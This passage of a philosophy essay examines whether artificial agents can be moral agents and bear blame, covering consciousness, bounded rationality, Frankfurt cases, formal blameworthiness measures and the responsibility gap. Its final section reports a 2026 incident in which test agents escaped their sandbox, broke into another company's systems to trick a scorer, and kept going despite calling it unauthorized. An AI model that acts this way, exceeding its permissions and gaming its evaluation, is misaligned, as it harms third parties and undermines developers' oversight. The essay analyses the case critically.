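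Semler objects that the argument about rules counts against building a moral agent from a rulebook but has nothing to do with consciousness, and that a machine might deliberate in some other way. Language models make her objection stronger than it would have been in 2015, because no programmer wrote the rules by which they discuss a moral problem. Critics can therefore no longer assume that a machine's moral competence must come from explicit rules, though the lack of such rules does not show that language models act for the right reasons.

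### Semler's argument, capacity by capacity

Semler imagines engineers who can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that they could build a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, she accepts demanding criteria for moral agency and tries to show that a being without consciousness could meet them.

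She does require what philosophers call access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when it is available to an agent's other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning. A zombie that touched a hot stove would feel no pain, but it would have access consciousness, because it would register the damage, pull its hand away and remember to be careful next time.

To be responsible, an agent must first be able to act. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but she need not feel anything in believing it. A lecturer who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may have no feeling of wanting it. A popular theory going back to Hume defines a desire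 by the role it plays, together with beliefs, in producing action. If that theory is right, a state in a machine that played the same role could be a desire.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, including in new combinations, and that someone with moral concepts must at least be able to tell moral rules from conventions. People have two ways of thinking about pain, one that draws on how their own pain feels and one that they use for the pain of others. An unconscious robot would have only the second, but it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes the way people behave. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

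The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies. He argues that she can make many correct inferences about red but cannot grasp how colours affect people's moods, because those effects depend on what colours look like. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she can also learn that blue makes people feel calm and how the brain produces that effect.

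Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and change its decision when the reasons change. If a man can get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander, he must notice the danger and count it against taking that path. Someone dividing money between two people should be ready to divide it differently if she learns that one stole from the other. The clinic's exercise with the altered letters is a test of this last ability, and the clinic can run it without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

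Semler grants that feelings often help people notice reasons and act on them quickly, but she denies that they are necessary. People sometimes follow an argument to its conclusion without feeling its force, and sometimes do the right thing despite feelings that incline them otherwise. If a woman turned out to have made a long series of sensible and flexible moral decisions without any feelings affecting them, nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

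Moral understanding takes more than responding correctly to reasons, because someone could do that by following a rulebook she did not understand. Semler adopts Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach a conclusion about a similar case. These are reasoning abilities, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience.

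The main objection is that understanding requires empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Psychopaths tend to have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and some philosophers infer that moral agents need the affective kind. Semler suggests that psychopaths might instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that other defects in their ability to govern themselves might explain their failures. She adds that people can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they have no idea what its suffering is like.

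### Motivation, and where the argument is weakest

An agent could have all four capacities and still not care enough to use them. People often help others because helping feels good or because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and an unconscious agent would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the view that everyone acts only for the sake of such feelings, which is a form of psychological egoism. Kantians hold that people can do their duty whatever they feel. An unconscious agent could desire that others be well off, and it might have fewer selfish desires than a human, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

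This reply doesn't show that people could be moved to act without feeling anything. Rejecting egoism only means accepting that they sometimes aim at something other than their own pleasure. A man who pulls a child out of a pond may be thinking only about the child but still jump in because he is alarmed. Véliz can agree that he is unselfish and maintain that an agent without feelings would never have jumped. To answer her, Semler has to rely on the theory that a desire is whatever does the job of a desire, which Véliz would presumably dispute.

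The argument about action has a similar difficulty. Semler says that she needs to show only that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no experience. But her robot would have no experiences at all, so *all* of its desires would have to be like the lecturer's desire for a marker. Some members of a household can live on what the others earn, but it does not follow that nobody in the household needs to earn anything. Unfelt desires might likewise depend on felt ones. The lecturer wants the marker in order to teach, and wants to teach because she enjoys it or cares about her students. Semler follows this chain some way and says that it is unclear whether it must end in a feeling. Her doubt is reasonable, but it leaves open whether an agent could have only unfelt desires.

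Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding, as she partly recognises. Her examples are of people who understand things they have never experienced, but all of these people are conscious. Someone who has never been a refugee has still been frightened and homesick. Véliz claims that a moral agent needs a small core of experience from which to extrapolate, and examples of conscious people extrapolating cannot refute this. Semler responds that extrapolation often fails. For example, someone who has been sad should not assume that she therefore understands depression. But this shows that a little experience is not always enough for understanding, and Semler needs to show that none is necessary.

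Semler therefore relies on the example of the zombie. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible if it has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Readers will mostly keep the views they started with, since those who think that understanding consists in abilities will see no reason, while those who think that it requires experience will say that the zombie only appears to understand. Semler acknowledges that no such being exists, that her claim is partly speculative, and that she has not persuaded anyone whose theory of responsibility gives a central place to emotions. She claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof onto those who say that consciousness is necessary.

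Her argument about reasons-responsiveness seems to succeed. If an agent notices the relevant facts, gives them weight and changes course when the facts change, a critic needs to explain what is missing. Her argument does not defend present systems, however. She explicitly excludes simple chatbots from the class of moral agents. She grants that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately, but does not commit to the claim that they possess those concepts.

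Her conclusion also supports the possibility of pure agents, which can do wrong but cannot be wronged. If being a moral patient requires consciousness and being a moral agent does not, the robot in her thought experiment would be a pure agent.

### Rationality with limited resources

If consciousness is not necessary for moral agency, perhaps an artificial agent needs only enough intelligence of the right kind. The most developed version of this idea starts from computational rationality, which means choosing as well as possible with limited information, time and computing power.

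The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the underlying idea, which he called bounded rationality, in 1955. He argued that real decision-makers lack much of the information that rational choice theory assumes they have, and cannot fully process the information they do have. A theory of rationality should therefore take account of limits inside the agent as well as those in its surroundings.

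In the late 1980s the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that machines use methods that give a rough answer early and improve it if there is time, because an exact calculation of expected utility often takes too long to be useful. The program also has to decide how long to continue, by weighing the gain from a more precise answer against the loss from delay. For example, suppose that a program for sending out ambulances has a plan with an expected utility of 70, and that ten more seconds of computing would produce one with an expected utility of 76, before counting the delay. If the delay lowers that figure by 8, to 68, the program should act at once. If the delay lowers it by only 4, to 72, the program should keep computing.

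In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian added a standard of success called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program, given the same hardware and access to the same information, would do better overall. Such an agent may still make choices that a perfectly rational agent would not.

Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, applies this framework to artificial moral agency. He defines an artificial moral agent, in a weak sense, as a computational agent that people can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. Supporters of what he calls strong machine ethics think that enough computational intelligence could make a machine a full moral agent. Supporters of the weak version, including Mabaso, think that some moral decisions require capacities beyond rationality, and that machines will have only a functional kind of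 morality.

His argument has two main premises. He claims that a computer can have the capacities a moral agent needs, which he defines using Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He also claims that moral decisions face the same limits as other decisions, because a moral agent has too little time, information and computing power to consider everything that matters. He concludes that making moral decisions by computer is a special, if complicated, case of computational rationality, so methods developed for the general problem should help with the moral one. He supports this further by noting that researchers in both fields have come to favour combining explicit models or principles with learning from experience.

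Mabaso sketches a design to go with the argument. One part of the program examines the situation and chooses an ethical framework and a procedure, much as Horvitz's program decides how long to compute. Other parts carry out the procedure, learn from the results, and give people an explanation they can understand.

He means the title of his thesis to admit that robots are not human beings and that, with present technology, they may not be able to be ethical in the way people are. He also concedes that a machine without consciousness or mental states could not be a full moral agent. He places such a machine somewhere between a rattlesnake and a human being, expects it to do best in narrow settings such as loan approval, and doesn't know how it would represent the moral values it learned.

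The second premise is plausible, and the booking agent illustrates it well. The first is a problem because Mabaso's definition requires that people can *appropriately* hold the agent responsible, but Floridi and Sanders designed their criteria to cover moral agency without responsibility, and even a spam filter can meet them. Mabaso could drop responsibility from his definition, which would then describe a machine that makes acceptable decisions under pressure. He could instead keep it and add capacities such as understanding and control, but he would need a separate argument that a computer can have them.

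### Breadth, depth and regret

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a more exact account of what limited resources do to moral decisions. They picture a moral situation as a network. The points are people, groups or anything else that matters morally, and a line between two points means that the state of one can directly affect the state of the other. An agent that cannot keep track of the whole network must simplify it in two respects:

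- Moral breadth is how much of the network the agent represents, measured as the number of points plus the number of lines. An agent reduces breadth by lumping several people together as a group, but it must then treat them all alike.
- Moral depth is how many steps into the future the agent follows the consequences of an act.

Both use up resources. In the simplest cost model that Kanwal and colleagues consider, an agent with breadth *b* and depth *H* pays

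Cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

where α, β and *p* are fixed numbers and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of working out what happens next. With a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth. If α, β and *p* are all 1, an agent with a budget of 120 can look 11 steps ahead with a breadth of 10, but only 5 steps ahead with a breadth of 20 and 2 with a breadth of 40.

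Kanwal and colleagues use "moral regret" to mean the value lost because an agent had to simplify, not a feeling of remorse. They assume there is a correct measure of how good each state of the network is, and add up this measure over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. Moral regret is the total for the best available act minus the total for the act the agent chose.

Their worked example concerns moderation on a social network with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector", through whom all polarisation passes from the extremists to the moderates. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. A sanction immediately makes a user less polarised but also causes resentment, which raises polarisation and fades by 5% at each step. The table gives the value of each option, where numbers closer to zero are better.

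| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction extremists | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. But the connector has links to everyone, and over the following steps its resentment spreads to the whole network. A moderator that looks ten steps ahead predicts this and sanctions only the extremists. The short-sighted choice has a regret of −0.634 − (−0.955), or about 0.32.

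Too little breadth causes the same harm in a different way. If the moderator treats the two extremists and the connector as one group, it cannot sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector, however far ahead it looks, and its regret is again about 0.32. Similarly, a booking agent that represents patients only by how long they have waited cannot put the woman with the lump first, even with a faster computer.

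Kanwal and colleagues conclude that agents with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited resources differently. They also suggest that some apparent moral failings are failures of computation, though they say this doesn't excuse the failings.

Like Mabaso's proposal, this is a theory of competent performance. The measure of value and the rules for how the network changes are given in advance, and the agent's task is to get as close as it can to the best result. A program could have no regret and still not understand why polarisation is bad. A chess program also loses value when it stops searching too soon, but nobody thinks it has done wrong.

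The framework bears on responsibility in one way, because people usually excuse those who could not have done better. The network in the example has five points and six lines, so its breadth is 11. With α, β and *p* still set to 1, looking two steps ahead uses 33 units of budget and looking ten steps ahead uses 121. A moderator with a budget of 40 cannot look ten steps ahead, whereas one with a budget of 130 could have and was careless if it didn't. This distinction resembles the one courts draw between accidents and negligence. But the framework separates excusable mistakes from inexcusable ones only among agents that are already fit for blame. When a program's budget is too small, whoever set it may also be to blame. An obvious candidate is a company that paid for two steps when it could cheaply have paid for ten.

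### Asking how to treat machines instead

Behdadi and Munthe doubt that more work on the conditions for moral agency, even if it settled the debate, would do much to help anyone decide what to do about machines. They describe a "standard" view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and a "functionalist" view, which requires only the behaviour that supporters of the standard view would treat as a sign of those things. They find the key terms so confused that it is often unclear whether two opponents disagree or are answering different questions.

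Johansson accepted in 2010 that a moral agent may need real mental states, perhaps including consciousness, but pointed out that people can recognise such states only by their observable signs. She proposed treating any machine that shows these signs *as if* it had the states. In practice she would treat the machine just as a functionalist would, although she can keep the standard view's definition.

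Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far people ought to include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility, rather than what conditions a moral agent must meet. This question is moral and practical, and its answer may differ from one practice to another.

At the clinic, for instance, it makes sense to ask the booking agent why it passed over the woman with the lump, if its explanations reliably reflect how it decides. It also makes sense to correct the agent and to limit which bookings it can make without approval. It would make much less sense to accept its apology on the woman's behalf, and it would be wrong to let the agent take the blame if that let the clinic's managers avoid blame. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the agent is a moral agent.

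People would still have to consider the agent's capacities. Whether to ask it for reasons depends on whether it responds to reasons, and whether it is cruel to punish it depends on whether it can suffer. But under the proposal, each capacity matters for a particular practice, so people can make some decisions before settling questions about every capacity. Semler makes a compatible point about judges. She argues that anyone who objects to robots sentencing criminals because they are unconscious must explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing.

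## If an agent always takes its best option, can it be blamed for the result?

Suppose a farm uses a program to decide when to spray its fields. At noon there is a breeze, and the program can either spray at once or wait for a calm evening. It estimates a 30% chance that spraying at noon will carry pesticide onto a neighbour's hives and kill her bees. Waiting lowers the chance to 10%, but pests will eat some of the crop in the meantime. The program assigns a utility of −50 to the death of the bees and −20 to the crop loss. The expected utility of spraying at noon is 0.3 × (−50) = −15, and that of waiting is 0.1 × (−50) − 20 = −25. The program sprays at noon, and the bees die.

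A perfect maximiser with these beliefs and utilities had to spray at noon. It would have waited only if it had counted the bees as a loss of more than 100, or if it had believed the breeze was more dangerous. But it did not choose its utilities, which engineers set, or its beliefs, which came from sensors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. The agent must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to consider the possible consequences, and acted freely, which rules out actions that outside forces completely determined. The program caused the harm and had an estimate of the risk, but it seems unable to meet the condition on freedom.

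The program could have done otherwise in the sense that it would have waited if its utilities had given more weight to bees. But with its utilities, its beliefs and the weather exactly as they were, it would spray every time. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires the ability to act differently with everything else held fixed, so they would not hold the program responsible. They would say the same of human beings if prior causes settled everything people do. It's uncertain whether prior causes do settle this, but a perfect maximiser with a single best option must, by definition, take it.

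### Frankfurt's example

Compatibilists think an agent can be blamed even if it could not have acted otherwise. Their best-known support is a story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and waits to see whether Jones will do it unprompted. If Jones holds back, Black will step in and make him do it. Jones poisons Smith for reasons of his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet most people who hear the story blame him, because Black made no difference to what he did.

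The story of Black and Jones doesn't carry over directly to the spraying program. Black only rules out Jones's alternatives, while the program's utilities and beliefs rule out its alternatives and also produce its act. An incompatibilist can therefore blame Jones and still excuse the program. Compatibilists reply that an agent whose utilities and beliefs produce its act is simply acting on its own view of things. A father who loves his son so much that he cannot hit him still deserves credit for his gentleness, although the same love rules out the alternative and explains what he does.

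In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that an agent's responsibility for an action depends on whether the process that actually led to it responds to reasons. The process must enable the agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and there must be at least some cases in which it would lead the agent to act on them.

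The spraying program responds to some reasons. If its sensors had shown a strong wind and a 60% chance of harm, spraying at noon would have had an expected utility of −30, and it would have waited. But its utility function limits the reasons it can respond to. If the neighbour explained that the hives were her only income, the program couldn't take this into account unless an engineer changed the figure of 50. On this view, being a perfect maximiser neither excuses the program nor makes it responsible. Its responsibility depends on how much of what matters morally its utilities and beliefs can reflect.

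### Values that someone else installed

An agent could respond to reasons very well and still owe all its values to somebody else's plan. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, so she assembles a fertilised egg that will grow into a man called Ernie, who will think the matter over calmly, judge it best to bring the event about, and do so on time. Many people hesitate to blame Ernie, but if he isn't to blame, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic world would be.

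An engineer who writes a utility function is in some ways closer to Diana than a parent is, because she can often calculate what the program will do with it. Some compatibilists think Ernie is responsible and his origin is irrelevant. Fischer and Ravizza also require a certain history, in which the agent has come to see itself as the source of its behaviour and as a fair target of other people's reactions. Ernie could meet this condition by growing up among people who praise and scold him, but the spraying program does not meet it.

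Blaming Ernie would not excuse Diana. If a woman hires a killer, both can be fully to blame for the death. So the engineers' responsibility for a program's values doesn't by itself show that the program has no responsibility. If a program ever did become responsible, that would not excuse its engineers.

### Is random sampling a kind of choice?

Language models often give different answers to the same question. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this variation does not give them the freedom that a strict maximiser lacks.

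A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure then picks one. The procedure may always take the most likely token, or draw at random from the most likely few. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. Suppose the clinic's booking agent gives a probability of 0.9 to booking the woman with the lump and 0.1 to booking the man with the bad knee. If the procedure draws at random, the woman has to wait in about one run in ten. Few people would call that draw a free decision to pass her over. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output harder to predict without making anyone its author, and this seems right.

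It settles less than the title of his paper suggests. If the clinic switches the randomness off, the agent will book the woman every time, and someone still has to explain why it gave booking her a probability of 0.9. If removing the lump from her doctor's letter would have lowered that probability to 0.2, the agent's probabilities respond to her illness, and the sampling only adds noise. Sampling cannot make a model responsible, but it doesn't rule out responsibility either.

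Keshet argues more broadly that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own and have "intrinsic intentionality", meaning that its states are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations among tokens and have no access to what the tokens refer to.

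Part of Keshet's evidence is that training teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no role in training. This describes only the first stage of training for most current language models. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Such a model has learned from the results of its own outputs as well as from text. That doesn't show that its states mean anything to it, but Keshet can no longer base his argument on next-token prediction alone.

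He considers the objection from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to the system. But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, define a belief by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. They compare it to a hard drive, which is defined by what it does in a computer, whether it is made of metal platters or memory chips. On their account, roughly, a system believes a claim if it is disposed to reason and act as though the claim were true.

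Unlike a thermometer, an agent that reads a letter, ranks a patient by it, notices a contradiction in her file and changes the ranking is using what it has read, so "mistaken" seems a better word for its errors than "faulty". Keshet would say that the content still means nothing to the agent. A functionalist will ask what such meaning adds to the content's causal role, and Keshet gives no test that would separate the two. Ma and Valton themselves would settle for "belief-like states", and they allow that current systems may lack the agency of real believers.

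Keshet grants compatibilists that free will doesn't require indeterminism, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a language model does. Both could govern it, just as both neurons and reasons govern what people do, and a test like the clinic's altered letters could show whether a model responds to reasons. Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People do this too, but someone who did it constantly and never noticed would be a poor candidate for blame.

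His more convincing claim is that models do not treat their outputs as their own. This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's condition about history. A compatibilist who accepts that condition has a reason to agree with his conclusion about present systems, even if she rejects his account of meaning.

### A formula for blame

Decision theorists can say how much blame an act deserves without deciding what makes an agent free. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They start from the extra probability of harm that an act brings compared with some alternative. They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more. For an act *a* and an alternative *a′*:

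Blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* = δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

- δ is the probability of the harm if the agent does *a*, minus its probability if the agent does *a′*. If the result is negative, δ is 0.
- c(*a*) and c(*a′*) are the expected costs of the two acts, which can include effort, time, danger and distress.
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. It sets how much costs matter, and the larger it is, the less they excuse.

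The agent's overall blameworthiness for the harm is the highest figure that any available alternative gives.

For the spraying program, δ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Waiting costs 20 more than spraying at noon. If N is 100, the blameworthiness of spraying at noon is 0.20 × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.16. The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.16 |
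| N is 25 | 0.04 |
| N is 1,000 | 0.196 |
| Waiting costs 80 more, not 20 | 0.04 |
| The program put the risk at noon at 12%, not 30% | 0.016 |

An extra option can also raise blameworthiness. Suppose the program could have sent the neighbour a message asking her to close the hives, which would have cost 5 and cut the risk to 5%. Compared with sending the message, spraying without warning has a blameworthiness of 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. It seems unfair to count this option if the program had no way of knowing about it. In a related logical model from *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018), an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew that it could prevent the outcome and knew how.

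The figure in the last row of the table is low because the program underestimated the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think an agent's own estimate should always count. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is safe, and a doctor may believe a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In such cases they would use the probabilities the agent should have had. For a program with a badly placed wind sensor, this seems to shift the fault to whoever installed the sensor, since the program could not have looked for better evidence.

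A harder problem is that the formula includes how much the agent minds the alternative but not how much it cares about the victim. A program that gave the bees no weight would still score 0.16, while one that counted the same delay as a loss of 80 would score only 0.04. Caring a great deal about one's own losses is therefore an excuse, which rewards greed. One could instead use the losses that a reasonable person would assign, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect little agreement about what those are.

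They avoid the original puzzle by making an assumption. They mention the worry that agents in a deterministic world could never have done otherwise, but set it aside and "implicitly assume that agents always have choices". They count as an alternative any act on the list of acts the agent can perform, even one that a perfect maximiser would never pick. The formula gives an incompatibilist no reason to change their mind, and it also assigns a number to a thermostat if someone lists the thermostat's settings as acts. It is more useful for comparing acts by agents that people already think fit for blame.

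Their account of intention applies more directly to maximisers. They count an act as intended if the agent had at least two options and none had a higher expected utility than the one it took. A perfect maximiser with more than one option therefore intends everything it does. On this account, taking the best option, which at first seemed to excuse the agent, makes the act intentional.

Intending an outcome also requires, roughly, that the agent would not have done the act if the act had made no difference to that outcome. The spraying program would have sprayed at noon even if the bees had been safe, so it did not intend to kill them. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and her act carries no extra burden and is certain to kill that person. Her blameworthiness for the death is 1, but she did not intend it either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that many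 people would call her responsible but not blameworthy, and they leave open how to combine blame with intention.

The formula gives a different result for Frankfurt's story. Suppose the poison is certain to work, and Jones thinks there is a 90% chance that Black would have Smith killed anyway. Then δ is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If Jones is certain that Black would do so, his blameworthiness for Smith's death is 0, even though he means to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army will install whatever the result, but it is hard to accept for a poisoner. In the usual version, Jones knows nothing about Black, so he believes Smith will die only if he poisons him, and his score is high. Even if Jones knew Black's whole plan, he would be fully blameworthy for the narrower outcome that Smith dies by poison.

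### Blame in groups

The same difficulty arises whenever many agents can each say that the harm would have happened anyway. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each man is nearly certain that ten others will overfish, so he takes his best option and overfishes too. His choice barely changes the probability that the fish will die, so his blameworthiness is close to 0, even though the fishermen together kill all the fish.

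Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure how blameworthy the group is. This depends on how much the fishermen could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, and how hard coordinating would have been. The group is very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language.

They then divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. An agent's share is the average amount it adds to the group's score, over all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose the spraying program's maker could have prevented some of the risk alone, for a score of 0.2, and the farm could have prevented less alone, for a score of 0.1. Together they could have prevented much more, for a score of 0.5. The maker adds 0.2 if it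 joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.3. The farm adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its share is 0.2. Friedenberg and Halpern show that only this method meets three conditions they consider natural, including that the shares add up to the group's score.

The main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees the bill should pass, but the first five members vote no, and it fails. Member 1 believed each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed any group of *n* members could put pressure on colleagues, at a cost of 100*n*, and raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000.

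| Member | Difference from member 1 | Committee's score | Her own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | She thought pressure would raise chances by only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | She thought the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3 thought the committee could do less, so the committee's score falls, but her share rises slightly because, given that belief, her vote mattered more. Member 6 voted the right way and still gets a little blame. Each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the committee has several scores for one failed bill. Friedenberg and Halpern let whoever applies the method decide whose beliefs to use.

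The requirement that shares add up is also open to doubt. It means adding another guilty party can reduce everyone else's share, which does not fit the case of the hired killer and the woman who paid him. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided at all, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient.

### The responsibility gap

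If the machine can't be responsible, there may be nobody left to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". He argued that the less people can control or intervene in what a machine does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and found none of them a fair target of blame when the weapon chooses to attack people it should have spared. The argument runs roughly as follows:

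1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could have controlled or foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns and acts by itself can cause harm that its makers and users could neither control nor foresee.
3. So there are harms for which it is not fair to blame any person.
4. It is not fair to blame the machine either.
5. So there are harms for which it is not fair to blame anyone, although people would expect someone to answer for them.

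Sparrow supported the fourth step with a version of the argument from punishment. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

Some replies say that responsibility always stays with people. Keshet assigns it to designers, deployers, users and institutions. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only human participants can be accountable for what a language model produces, however capable it becomes. On this view, taking on a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and a system doesn't gain that place by performing well. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place. These arguments support the fourth step but don't challenge the second, because even if only people can be responsible, it doesn't follow that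 some person is responsible for every harm.

The second step is the weakest, because people can foresee that a machine may do something harmful without foreseeing what. A company that releases an unpredictable program can be at fault for taking the risk, and the blameworthiness formula requires only the probability of harm beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when few people knew about worms. It spread much faster than he expected. He had some excuse that a programmer who did the same today would not have. Such responsibility gaps tend to close as people learn what a technology can do.

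Blame is often hard to assign because many people contributed to a harm. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to six patients, which contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to earlier accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, since each failure alone might not have been fatal. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Friedenberg and Halpern's method suits it well, because a group can be very blameworthy under it even when each member alone could have changed little.

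### Agents that broke into another company's systems

A case from July 2026 tests these arguments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

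Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less interested in stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings are provisional because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

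If the agents wanted a passing score, they chose badly. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, and the break-in gained them nothing. An agent can take what looks like its best option and be wrong about its situation, but a false belief about a scorer does not excuse harming a third party. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning and then returned to the goal. Another declined to take part. This looks like some responsiveness to reasons, though weak and uneven, and the recorded reasoning may not show what drove the agents.

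Under the formula, how blameworthy the agents were would depend heavily on whose costs one used. The alternative was to stop and fail the test. A reasonable person would consider that a tiny loss compared with breaking into another company's systems. For an agent that training had pushed to succeed almost no matter what, it might have been a large one. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. It seems equally perverse to excuse the agents because of their persistence and to ignore the role of the people who trained them.

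OpenAI's position fits the second step of the gap argument poorly. Nobody there directed the attack or, as far as is known, predicted it. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team had seen some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had also run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on those products would have detected the activity as unsafe. So OpenAI's choice can be compared with the alternative of testing with those guardrails on. To quantify its blame,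 one would have to estimate how likely a break-in seemed beforehand and how much the guardrails would have spoiled the test.

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had driven the incident and said it had a responsibility to identify and prepare for the risks of more capable systems. In August it explained what had gone wrong in training and oversight, and promised better isolation, closer monitoring and stricter requirements on how models behave. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' aims and conduct, as of security. The company could accept accountability in this way without settling who was at fault. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but that does not rule out carelessness.

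Perhaps no single employee knew enough to deserve much blame. One team had seen the warning signs, other people decided to resume the tests, and still others had designed the training. If companies can be responsible agents, as List and Pettit hold, these people's combined knowledge may count as OpenAI's. Otherwise, the people involved could still be blameworthy as a group, to the extent that they could easily have shared what they knew.

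## Does reason alone require a rational agent to act morally?

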